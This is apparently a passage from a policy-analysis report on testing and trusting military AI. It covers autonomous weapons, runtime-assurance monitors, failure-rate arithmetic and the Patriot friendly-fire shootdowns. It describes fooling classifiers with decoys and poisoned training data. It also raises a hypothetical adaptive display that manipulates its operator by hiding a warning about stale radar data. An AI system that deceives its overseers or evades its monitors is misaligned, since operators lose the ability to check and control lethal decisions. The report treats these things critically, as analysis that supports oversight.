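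The heart-rate finding is even weaker. The study lost much of its biometric data because of the simulator's metal shell and experimenters' mistakes. The remaining data showed a statistically significant difference around the moments when participants learned whether they had been right, but the averages differed by only 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, against a typical spread of about 0.28. That difference is too small to show what one pilot feels at a given moment. Learning that they had just bombed a decoy might also change a pilot's heart rate regardless of trust.

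CAE USA, which employs both researchers, funded the study. The study's most useful feature is that the system was sometimes wrong. Later studies could report separately how often pilots accepted good and bad recommendations.

### Soldiers and armed robots

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon set up in 2023, has worked with soldiers who use armed drones and four-legged robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes data from 114 soldiers at six events.

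| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed robot in simulation |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained and fought with simulated munitions over three weeks |
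| Engineering event | 23 | Used networked robots and AI mission planning in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained with an armed robot (6) |

The team wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones had come mostly from civilians or inexperienced troops. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" on things like covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. A statistical analysis split the answers into four groups. Three were about following the mission plan, negligence or danger, and comparison with a soldier. In the fourth, oddly, positive questions about trust counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concede that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some of its questions were confusing.

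The result also fits Tate's argument in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* that treating trust in military AI as a single thing isn't useful. For example, a soldier may expect a robot to follow the plan but still not want to walk in front of it.

The live-fire event came closest to testing calibration, because three groups of soldiers used the drone with different levels of success. It ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it completed a round of practice. CaTE's researchers have not published any calibration results from the six events, including whether trust followed these differences in performance. They were still collecting and analysing data when they described the programme in 2025.

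### After a failure or a software update

How far trust should fall after a failure depends on what operators learn from it. If a classifier has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases, one more error lowers its record from 95% to about 94.9%, and a crew that stops using it because of that error is overreacting. But if the error happened because low sun blinded the camera, the crew should trust the classifier much less at dusk and about as much as before at noon.

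Testers can check whether a crew has learned when a classifier is likely to fail by planting a failure, then comparing how often the crew accepts correct recommendations in similar and different conditions. Suppose the crew accepted 95% of correct recommendations before a failure at dusk and afterwards accepts 60% at both dusk and noon. The crew has learned that the classifier can fail but not when. Testers should measure again after another 50 or 100 cases, because the initial drop may fade at dusk as well as at noon.

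A software update can make a crew's experience misleading even if the software improves. Suppose an update raises the AI in the earlier example from 90 correct cases in 100 to 94. Of its six errors, two are of a kind operator B knows and four are of a new kind. B catches the two familiar errors, misses the four new ones and still rejects five correct recommendations out of habit. The team now gets 94 + 2 − 5 = 91 cases right, one fewer than before the update. B's over-reliance rate has risen from 30% to 67%, although B is behaving as before.

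Tests of the software alone can show an overall improvement even when an update introduces new kinds of error. Before an update reaches a crew, developers should list the kinds of case it newly gets wrong as well as those it fixes, so that the crew can practise on examples of both. They should do the same when an update changes how cautious the system is, because a familiar confidence score may no longer mean the same thing.

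### When to retrain and when to withdraw

Retraining makes sense when the system performs as expected but the crew doesn't use it well. A unit could test each crew every few months and after every significant update. It could then retrain any crew that accepts more than an agreed share of the planted errors or rejects too many good recommendations. It should set both limits, since crews penalized only for over-reliance can learn to reject every recommendation. The limits should depend on the harm each mistake would do.

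Withdrawing a system makes sense when it no longer performs as expected at approval, or when the crew has no way to catch its errors. For frequent, minor errors, the unit can set a statistical threshold. If it expects 10 errors in 100 cases, it will see 17 or more by chance in only about one in 50 such batches, so 17 is a reasonable point at which to suspend the function and investigate. A single grave error is enough to justify suspension. If an air defence system labels one friendly aircraft as a missile, the unit should suspend automatic fire until someone knows why.

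Withdrawal can be limited to a single function or condition, such as identifying vehicles at dusk. This matters in air defence because switching off the whole system may leave the unit unprotected. For example, a commander might keep using the radar and tracking but require a second source before firing.

If retrained crews still score no better than the machine alone, more training is unlikely to help. They may need different information or more time, or the approval step may serve no purpose.

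### Displays that adapt to measured trust

Some researchers want to measure trust continuously and adjust the display to correct it. Taylor's slides on SoarTech's dogfighting work describe a system that would estimate the pilot's trust from behaviour and physiological signals, compare that with an estimate of how well the AI is doing, and change what the pilot sees. One version showed the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. In a study Taylor cites, every kind of cue tested improved trust calibration compared with no cue.

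Such a display could also manipulate the operator. It might, for example, detect a raised heart rate, infer distrust and hide a warning that the radar data are old. The operator would then approve the strike believing the evidence is sound. Even if the strike turned out to be justified, the display would have taken part of the decision away from the operator. A supplier whose contract rewards high usage would also have a reason to tune the display to increase trust.

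Taylor would presumably reply that calibration works in both directions, since according to the slides a display must sometimes prompt users to trust the system less. All displays influence people, and a fixed one that never flags old data can mislead just as badly. This answers the charge that adaptation always serves the machine, but it gives the officer no way to know whether a warning disappeared because the data improved or because the software classed the officer as too anxious.

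Measurements of trust can also be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 operators are over-trusting, and a detector is right 80% of the time for both them and the other 90. It will flag 8 of the 10, but also 18 of the 90, so most of the operators it flags are not over-trusting. The estimate of the AI's performance can be wrong too. Taylor reports that the chance of winning was hard to compute and had to be reliable to be useful. If the estimate is too optimistic, a display that "calibrates" pilots to it will lead them to over-trust the AI.

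A defensible adaptive display would use measured trust to add or emphasise true information, but never to hide a warning or alter a confidence figure. For example, if an officer has approved 12 recommendations in under two seconds each, the display could show that fact and note that a sensor has been unreliable since noon, both of which the officer can check. Operators should know what the system measures and be able to see the full display at any time. The log of what was on each screen should include every change the software made.

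## Establishing trust in a system that will act unsupervised

A commander who sends out an unsupervised system has to decide whether to trust it before switching it on, so the evidence for that decision has to exist by then. Retraining a crew or changing its display can't help when no crew is watching the system.

Testers can't show that a system deserves trust everywhere, so they have to specify where it does. An operating envelope is the set of places, times, targets and conditions for which testers have evaluated a system and officials have approved it. Outside the envelope, the system might still work, but the commander has no good reason to count on it.

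Suppose a navy has a drone that searches for enemy missile boats and attacks them without asking anyone. Its envelope might look like this:

| | Limit | What the drone does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A stretch of sea 40 km by 30 km, away from ferry routes | Turns back before it reaches the edge |
| Time | Two hours after launch | Stops searching and flies home |
| Targets | Two classes of missile boat | Leaves every other vessel alone |
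| Conditions | Daylight, with visibility above 5 km | Stops attacking and flies home |
| Navigation | Two independent position sources agree | Stops attacking and heads for open water by compass |

The drone can measure the time and estimate its position, so software can enforce its time and area limits. But it can't detect that a captured missile boat is now carrying refugees. The commander has to check for such changes before launch and keep the mission short enough that the findings still hold when the drone attacks.

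### From the first tests to the commander's briefing

Tests in the middle of the envelope show how well the drone works in ordinary conditions, and tests at the edges show whether the limits are in the right place. If the drone starts confusing trawlers with missile boats when visibility falls to 6 km, a limit of 5 km is too loose. Testers should also go past the edge, to 4 km, to check that the drone enforces the limit by detecting the low visibility and stopping its attacks.

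Conditions can also occur together, and six conditions with three settings each make 729 combinations. 300 trials can't cover them all, so testers have to infer how the drone will behave in the rest. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap for Pentagon testers, warns that they can't make this inference if the system is a black box, because they need to know what drives its decisions. A supplier can create the same problem by keeping its software secret, which the roadmap says has already happened with several systems.

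Testing against deception requires people whose job is to fool the drone. ARI cites research in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign, and an enemy could try something similar with a boat. Because the enemy will keep thinking of new tricks, Porter and colleagues want testers to compare how quickly an adversary can find a new weakness with how quickly developers can counter it. If the test team finds a new trick every three weeks and each repair takes ten, the drone will nearly always have a weakness that hasn't been fixed.

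An unsupervised drone may still have a radio link for recalling it, so testers should cut that link at awkward moments, for example just as a recall order goes out. Groups of drones need further tests. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) ask what an armed drone does when it loses its connection to the swarm. If the others have just learned that one boat is off limits, the isolated drone may still attack it.

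A ground robot can stop safely by halting and locking its weapon, but a drone has to come down somewhere that doesn't endanger people. Designers need to choose a stopping action for each phase of the mission, and testers need to trigger each one, including with a damaged sensor.

The commander then has to learn how the system behaves, including what it does automatically after a routine order. According to ARI, after the first Patriot shootdown of 2003 the Army put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Before the second, a tactical director ordered launchers back to ready as a preparation, and this automatically triggered an engagement. The director either hadn't known that it would or had forgotten. What-if questions like those suggested for convoy drivers would help commanders too, and the briefing should list untested situations.

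The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. A commander who wants to send the drone into a harbour should therefore ask for new tests first.

After a mission, the drone's own record may be the only evidence of why it attacked. Porter and colleagues recommend designing systems from the start to record and collect such data. But if a drone crashes, its record may be lost, so the surviving records can make the system look more reliable than it is. Having the drone send a short summary whenever a communications link is available would reduce this problem.

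The directive bases the tests for a software change on how the change affects the system's operating states, such as searching, attacking and returning. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again. For example, an update might let the drone resume its search if its navigation recovers on the way home. The update adds no new state, but the drone can now attack after it has stopped its search and turned back.

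### What a run of successful trials can show

Suppose the drone completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰*

as long as the trials are independent and representative of real missions. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. They can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, at which the drone would still pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time.

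The highest rate that testers can't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. A single failure raises that limit to 1.6%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

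They also have to decide what counts as a failure. The directive's broad definition includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. A single rate for all of these would mix missed targets with attacks on the wrong boat. Only trials with a fishing boat present help estimate how often the drone would attack one. If 60 of the 300 trials included a fishing boat, the drone might still attack nearly 5% of those it meets.

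At ten live trials a day, 30,000 would take more than eight years. Simulators are much faster, but they only measure how often the drone fails in a simulated sea. Porter and colleagues point out that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They suggest treating these like medical residents, who start with the least risky work under supervision. The drone could fly unarmed patrols and record which boats it would have attacked. This would provide many realistic trials. However, analysts would have to find out what each boat really was, and an enemy might save its best decoys for armed drones.

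Trials alone can't show that a system meets the strictest safety standards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the same arithmetic would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for over 340 years. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on evidence about how the system works.

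### Why war breaks the arithmetic

The calculation requires independent trials, but tests often share conditions. If testers fly 30 trials a day for ten days and the weather determines whether the drone fails, they have closer to ten independent trials than 300. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

The trials must also resemble the missions, but armed forces often can't know where they will fight next. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition was initially trained only on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the US tried to use Maven to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia invaded, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine.

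Training a system on varied data doesn't guarantee that it will work well outside the conditions it was tested in. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes a weapon that developers train on many landscapes but validate only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training included them. More tests in Europe would make the developers more confident without revealing the problem.

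An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for failures and causing them. Suppose the drone ignores any missile boat with a certain pattern of stripes, which appears by chance on one boat in 100,000. In 30,000 representative trials, there is a 74% chance that testers never see the pattern. If the enemy discovers it and paints it on every boat, the drone will ignore all of them, even though the drone has not changed and the testers' calculations were correct.

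A failure rate from testing describes how the system performs in conditions like those in the tests, so the commander still has to judge how closely today's mission resembles them.

### A simpler monitor for a complex controller

Engineers don't have to predict everything a complex controller might do if they limit what it can make the machine do. In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified program checks each command before the machine carries it out. The program lets safe commands through unchanged. When a command is unsafe, the program alters it or switches to a backup controller. Auto GCAS works like this, with a pilot in place of the complex software.

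Hobbs and colleagues express a safety limit as a quantity that must never fall below zero, such as the drone's distance from the edge of its permitted area. The monitor has to keep the machine in states from which the backup can still keep it within that limit. Checking only that the drone is still inside the area isn't enough, because it may already be too late to stop it from leaving. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't avoid crashing.

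A drone flying at 50 metres per second and banking at 45 degrees needs about 255 metres to turn away from a boundary straight ahead. If the monitor takes half a second to react, it must begin responding at least 280 metres from the boundary. This distance doesn't depend on why the AI was steering towards the boundary, so engineers can replace the AI without verifying the monitor again, as long as the aircraft and the limits stay the same.

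However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's model of the world. If that model omits a tailwind of 15 metres per second, the drone will overshoot the boundary by well over 100 metres. Engineers can add a margin for wind, but false position data is harder to allow for. If an enemy shifts the drone's estimated position by 5 km, the monitor will keep the drone inside an area 5 km from the intended one.

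Flight tests suggest the method can work on fast aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flights in the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the dogfighting programme. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to break the safety limits.

Most work on runtime assurance has dealt with dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends it to whole missions by checking whether a vehicle that follows a command could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor could keep the naval drone out of a ferry route and make it return while it still has fuel.

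A monitor of this kind can't judge whether a person is a lawful target. A surrendering soldier is protected, for example, but no sensor can measure surrender the way it measures distance. Engineers could add a second image classifier to look for raised hands, but they couldn't verify it the way they verify a boundary. The classifier might still be worth having if it could only veto attacks, because it would prevent some wrongful ones, though it would also block some lawful ones. A monitor can also forbid attacks within 500 metres of any hospital on a list, but this rule protects only the listed hospitals.

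### Handlers instead of users

Even with good tests and a monitor, somebody has to decide each time whether to launch the drone. Wood proposes treating that person as a handler, like a soldier who works with a combat dog. Handlers can't see how a dog thinks, but they have trained with it, know what upsets it and can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood argues that trust in opaque AI should come from similar familiarity, and that explanations can help but aren't enough.

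Handlers would be present while developers train the system. They would see its data and its mistakes, and would try to trick or break it themselves. After missions they would help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. They would also be responsible for what the system does, and it would be their job to refuse a mission they thought too dangerous for civilians.

This has an advantage over a briefing, because someone who has spent weeks making a drone mistake trawlers for missile boats is more likely to think of trawlers before launching it. But Wood also relies on handlers sensing that "something is off" and stepping in. If nobody will supervise the mission, they can do that only before launch. They may also have little to sense, because a classifier can label a trawler a missile boat with its usual high confidence, whereas a nervous dog often shows that it is nervous.

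Familiarity is also a poor guide to rare failures. A handler who has watched 1,000 runs without a wrong attack can't tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. (Wood acknowledges in a footnote that familiarity with an animal doesn't translate directly into predicting it, and that some technical knowledge is necessary.)

The comparison with dogs is weakest where it depends on each dog behaving independently. If each of 500 dogs has a 1 in 500 chance of biting a bystander on any given day, one dog will bite each day on average, and the handlers will soon learn what causes the bites. If 500 drones share software that fails in a kind of fog that occurs on one day in 500, each drone is as reliable as each dog, but the handlers may see no failures for a year or more before all 500 drones fail on the same day.

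Copying also helps, because what one handler learns about the software applies to every copy, whereas a dog's handler has to start again with the next dog. A force could so pool its handlers' reports. Wood recognises that failures can spread across networked machines, and that corrupted training data can cause mistakes unlike any animal's. He concludes that AI systems need much closer ties to their handlers than animals do.

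Software updates are harder to reconcile with the proposal because they can change a system overnight, unlike a dog. Wood would involve handlers in retraining, which might work for a small unit with its own system. If a supplier updates thousands of drones at once, most handlers can't have taken part in the retraining. Holding them responsible would be fair only if they had time to practise with the new version and could refuse to launch without being punished.

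Handlers can also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests having handlers bond instead with the software, which survives when a drone is lost. That might save some soldiers' lives, but it could make handlers reluctant to report that the software should be withdrawn.

### Whether current AI is reliable enough

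ARI argues that current AI can't be relied on to make lethal decisions unless a person can recognise and interrupt its failures. Machine-learning systems can fail without warning when conditions differ from their training data, and an enemy can create those conditions deliberately. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the system learns to misidentify certain vehicles. ARI accepts that jamming is the strongest reason to let a weapon act alone. But jamming also prevents anyone from recalling the weapon if it goes wrong.

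Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that failures can be hard to detect even after they happen, because the models are partly opaque. In their example, an AI system patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. They propose special regulation of AI weapons, which AI researchers would help write.

"AI" covers too many different things for one verdict on its reliability. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another, and that people should judge particular systems in particular uses. Armed forces have long had missiles that home in on radars by themselves, and others that can pick out one ship from a group. An article in War on the Rocks similarly notes that it is easier to imagine showing that an autonomous weapon works for some missions, such as attacking enemy ships, than for others.

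This reply is right that a drone hunting missile boats in an empty sea doesn't need the judgment required to hunt fighters in a town. But the record of older weapons is weak support for trusting newer ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking weapon from the 1980s, behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple. Decades of experience with it reveal little about how a neural network will classify boats.

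Judging systems one at a time can also lead to an unfavourable verdict. Wood and colleagues themselves question a South Korean anti-tank missile whose image-recognition software learned from more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that these would make less than ten hours of video. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly acknowledge, because carefully chosen images can be far more varied than ten hours of film. But the number of frames doesn't show that the missile is reliable, either. A buyer would need to know how often it picks the wrong vehicle, in which terrain, and over how many trials.

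ARI's argument is therefore too broad if it rules out every unsupervised use, but it is strong against attacks on people in places where civilians live. The envelope there would have to include conditions that no monitor can check, such as whether someone is surrendering, and the enemy can change what fighters look like within a day. For attacks on warships in a closed area, testers can at least describe the task and count the errors. But a commander under pressure may send a drone that has done well in open water into a harbour, where that record is little evidence that it can tell a missile boat from a ferry.

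## Deciding whether one architecture can serve both roles

The naval drone in the last example never had a supervisor. A navy might prefer a drone that is supervised while its radio works and operates alone when it doesn't. According to War on the Rocks, US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important to them. The cheapest way to get such a drone is probably to give a supervised drone a mode in which it can attack without human approval.

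Both modes would then use the same architecture, which is the way a system's models, control software, interfaces, links and rules of authority fit together. Some of these layers are safer to share than others.

### Which layers the two roles can share

| Layer | Can both roles use the same one? | What has to change without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception model | Usually | How confident it must be before the drone acts |
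| Planning software | In part | What happens when it needs an answer and nobody replies |
| Interface | In part | Warnings have to become rules |
| Computing and links | Only if everything essential is on board | The drone can't depend on a distant computer |
| Authority to act | No | Someone has to grant it separately and in advance |

The supervised and autonomous modes can share a perception model, but they need different confidence thresholds. The model turns camera and radar data into labels such as "missile boat" or "trawler". This task is the same with or without a supervising officer, so there is little reason to build two models. But designers may set the threshold with a supervisor in mind. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model reports every boat it labels a missile boat with at least 60% confidence, and a week of patrols produces 50 reports, 15 of which are actually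 trawlers. This may suit an officer who would rather reject 15 trawlers than miss a missile boat. If the drone attacks on its own at the same threshold, it attacks those 15 trawlers. At a threshold of 95%, the model might report 25 boats, only one of them wrongly, but it would miss 11 of the 35 missile boats it found before.

Planning software chooses routes and the order of attacks. If an officer is supervising, it can offer three plans, including a risky one, because the officer will choose between them. Without a supervisor, the drone carries out whichever plan the software ranks highest. The software may also stop to ask the operator a question, such as whether a boat with an unfamiliar flag is neutral. If designers let 30 seconds of silence count as permission, as they might for a ship under missile attack, every request will be approved while the link to the operator is broken.

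The interface contains safeguards that work only if someone reads them. An officer who sees that a position report is nine hours old can decide to wait. An autonomous drone needs a rule instead, such as never attacking on a report more than ten minutes old, and testers have to check that the rule works. The two roles can still share map symbols, mode names and the format of mission records, so a commander who knows the supervised drone can more easily understand a briefing on the autonomous one.

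Using the same model in both roles is difficult because the available computing power differs. A supervised drone can send its images to a large model in a data centre and wait a second for the label. A drone without a link needs a model small enough to run on board. Engineers may make one by compressing the large model, but the result is a different program, even though it has the same name and training data. Each model might get 10 of 200 images wrong, with only four errors in common. Operators who had learned which errors the large model makes would then have no experience of six of the small model's ten errors. Running the small model all the time avoids this, but the crew then has to work with a weaker model even when the link is good.

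Permission to use weapons in one mode can't carry over to the other. For example, an officer who agreed to check each attack hasn't agreed to attacks that nobody can check. Engineers can put the permission in a small, separate program that the AI cannot alter. The program releases a weapon only when the permission is valid for the current mode, place and time. Like the monitor that keeps an aircraft inside its boundary, it is simple enough to verify.

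### Why sharing is attractive

One reason to share an architecture is cost. If a navy maintains two perception models and both mistake a type of ferry for a missile boat, engineers have to find and fix the fault twice. Sharing also lets the autonomous mode run in the background during supervised missions, recording what it would have done alongside what the officer decided. Analysts can then examine the disagreements before anyone relies on the autonomous mode.

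If the same software runs the drone before and after contact is lost, crews and commanders who know how it searches, turns and comes home can also predict more of what it will do on its own. If separate software took over at that moment, it would need all the data the old software held. Suppose the drone is tracking twelve boats and the officer has ruled that the fourth is off limits. If the new software numbers the boats differently, it may attack the wrong one. A shared list of tracks keeps the officer's last instructions attached to the right boats.

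CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the drawbacks of separate software. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and its battlefield software, Delta, brings their data into one system. In the United States, by contrast, each service is building its own command software on top of or alongside Maven, and drone manufacturers ship control software that works only for their own drones. CSIS wants a single government-owned layer that can integrate any drone the military approves.

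Similarly, the US Air Force's common reference architecture for autonomy is meant to standardise how mission software connects to an uncrewed aircraft, so that the service can replace either one without rebuilding the other.

These are good arguments for sharing an architecture across many kinds of drone, but sharing one across two human roles is a separate question. A standard interface lets a squadron install a new supplier's software in an afternoon. The squadron still has to find out how that software behaves with and without a supervisor.

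### When the link fails

Suppose the drone makes 200 identifications and its classifier gets 5% of them wrong, which is 10 errors. An officer checking by radio catches 70% of the errors, so 3 remain. When the link fails, all 10 remain. The rate of uncorrected errors rises from 1.5% to 5%, even though the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

A commander who has seen only supervised missions will probably judge the drone by the three errors. Even a record that includes some time without a link can hide the problem. If the link is down for a tenth of the identifications, about 3.7 errors remain on average, which is close to the supervised result, but more than a quarter of those errors come from the 20 identifications that nobody checked.

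The autonomous mode therefore needs its own evidence of reliability. By the calculation in the previous section, testers would need about 200 independent identifications without an error to show with 95% confidence that it is as reliable as the supervised drone. They should run these tests in the conditions that cut the drone's link to its operator, because an enemy that is jamming the radio may also be jamming satellite navigation and laying smoke around its boats. If the classifier's error rate rises to 8% in those conditions, about 16 of the 200 identifications will be wrong.

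The officer's absence has one benefit, because supervisors also refuse some correct identifications. If the officer would have refused 5% of the 190 correct ones, the drone can now attack nine or ten more missile boats. That gain might justify seven extra errors if the drone mistakenly attacks empty decoys, but hardly if it attacks crewed trawlers.

The decision depends largely on whether the drone may look for new targets after losing contact or may only finish an attack that someone has approved. Wood and colleagues distinguish "last mile targeting", in which a weapon completes an attack after losing contact with its operator, from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. Operation Spiderweb was closer to last mile targeting, since operators had selected the drones' targets.

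If an officer approves an attack on a boat and the link fails eight seconds before impact, the drone only has to keep following that boat. This is easier than identifying a new target, though the drone might switch to another boat if the two cross in smoke. A sensible rule would be to break off the attack if the drone loses sight of the target for more than a second or two. The approval becomes less reliable as the flight gets longer, since a boat that was alone when the officer approved the attack may be beside a ferry ten minutes later.

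It is hard to tell how far current drones go beyond this. According to CSIS, most uncrewed systems crash or drift off course when they lose their link, although software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. CSIS reports that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as fielding "fully autonomous systems". These statements contradict each other unless CSIS uses "fully autonomous" to mean something weaker than end-to-end autonomy.

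The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this requirement.

The omission doesn't exempt such weapons from review. Under the 2023 text, a drone has an autonomous mode if the military intends it to choose new targets after losing its link. The Department of Defense requires senior approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, apart from the exemptions described earlier. But the old clause restricted what the software could do, while the definition that is now the main safeguard depends on what the military intends. A drone that can choose new targets, but that officials describe as semi-autonomous, would have broken the old rule and might satisfy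 the new one.

The exemption for supervised defences covers networked weapons that are not at the base they protect, so their supervisors may depend on a communications link. If the link fails, supervisors can no longer stop the weapons, even though the weapons were exempt from senior approval because supervisors could stop them. The exemption has no separate rule for this case, so designers should add one that prevents a weapon from firing by itself when the link fails, unless someone has approved it as an unsupervised system.

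### Two modes in one Patriot

For decades, the Patriot missile system has had a semi-automatic mode, in which a battery can't fire until an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers saying that the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying ballistic missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war.

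Letting the computer run the engagement made sense for Safeguard, because the tolerance for risk would have been very high in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile. When the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, official guidance was against using automatic mode. Crews switched to that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles came too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley believes the Army's satisfaction with Patriot led it to trust automatic mode more than it should have.

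In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the mode worked well against the threat it was meant for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in that war. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the batteries also shot down the British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18, so two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. (In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery in the belief that it was an enemy one.)

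Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. A test that counted mistakes per sortie would have made the system look very safe. Yet nearly a fifth of its engagements were against its own side, because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

Several faults were in the equipment. The system aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. In the F/A-18's case, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the jet.

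The order to ready the launchers, described in the previous section, led to the second shootdown because of confusion about the mode. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system could fire, so they had put launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. What a battery would do now depended on two settings:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
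|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

The two modes behave alike on standby, but an order to bring launchers to ready is a harmless preparation in one and close to an order to fire in the other. The director gave that order from battalion headquarters, and its effect depended on the mode set in the batteries below, so a label on the batteries' screens would not have been enough. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

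That training was a separate failure. After 1991 the Army cut its crews' training and gave the job to less experienced people. It taught them to trust the software and drilled them in set procedures, but gave them too little practice in thinking through unusual cases. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By that reasoning, a weapon can move from the supervised to the autonomous role even if nobody changes its mode setting.

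Doctrine was also wrong for the war, because it prepared crews for heavy missile attacks rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that batteries also had weak data links to other units, including the Navy's Aegis ships, so a crew could be "very much alone" in judging a track. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", which apparently meant batteries cut off from higher command. The poor links left crews nominally in charge without the information they needed to decide well.

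After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so this more or less removed Patriot from the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But when tests of software upgrades departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

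Two separate systems, one for missiles and one for aircraft, would have removed the confusion about modes. They wouldn't have repaired the identification equipment or prevented the false missile track, and the Army would have had to buy and crew more batteries. The reviews cover only the shared design, after it had failed, so they can't show how separate systems would have performed.

### What Aegis adds

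Aegis also offers manual and automatic modes. CSET's comparison of the two systems suggests that having both modes in one design doesn't determine how crews will use them.

Keeping a person in charge of firing isn't enough either. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong. In 1988, the captain of the *Vincennes* decided to fire after his crew had misread correct information from the ship's system. A rule to use manual mode whenever friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby might prevent some mistakes like the Patriot crews' but cause some like the *Vincennes* crew's.

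The comparison can't show which service has the safer arrangement, because it is based on three shootdowns in two wars fifteen years apart, and the crews faced different threats with different equipment.

### Whether cloud computing keeps a model out of weapons

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI presents where a model runs as a safeguard against autonomous use. The agreement covers the supply of models for classified work at the Pentagon. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of the safety filters, and some of its cleared staff stay involved. The company is confident that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons under this deal, because that "would require edge deployment", meaning that the model would have to run on or near the weapon.

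A drone that has lost its link can't consult a model in a data centre, but a cloud model could still be part of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is. While a link works, a cloud model could pick a target from satellite images and another program could pass the target to a missile. A cloud model could also choose targets before launch for a drone that then flies out of contact.

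CSIS argues more generally, without discussing OpenAI, that lethal decisions are moving from the drone to the command software above it. It wants the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets, wherever that software runs.

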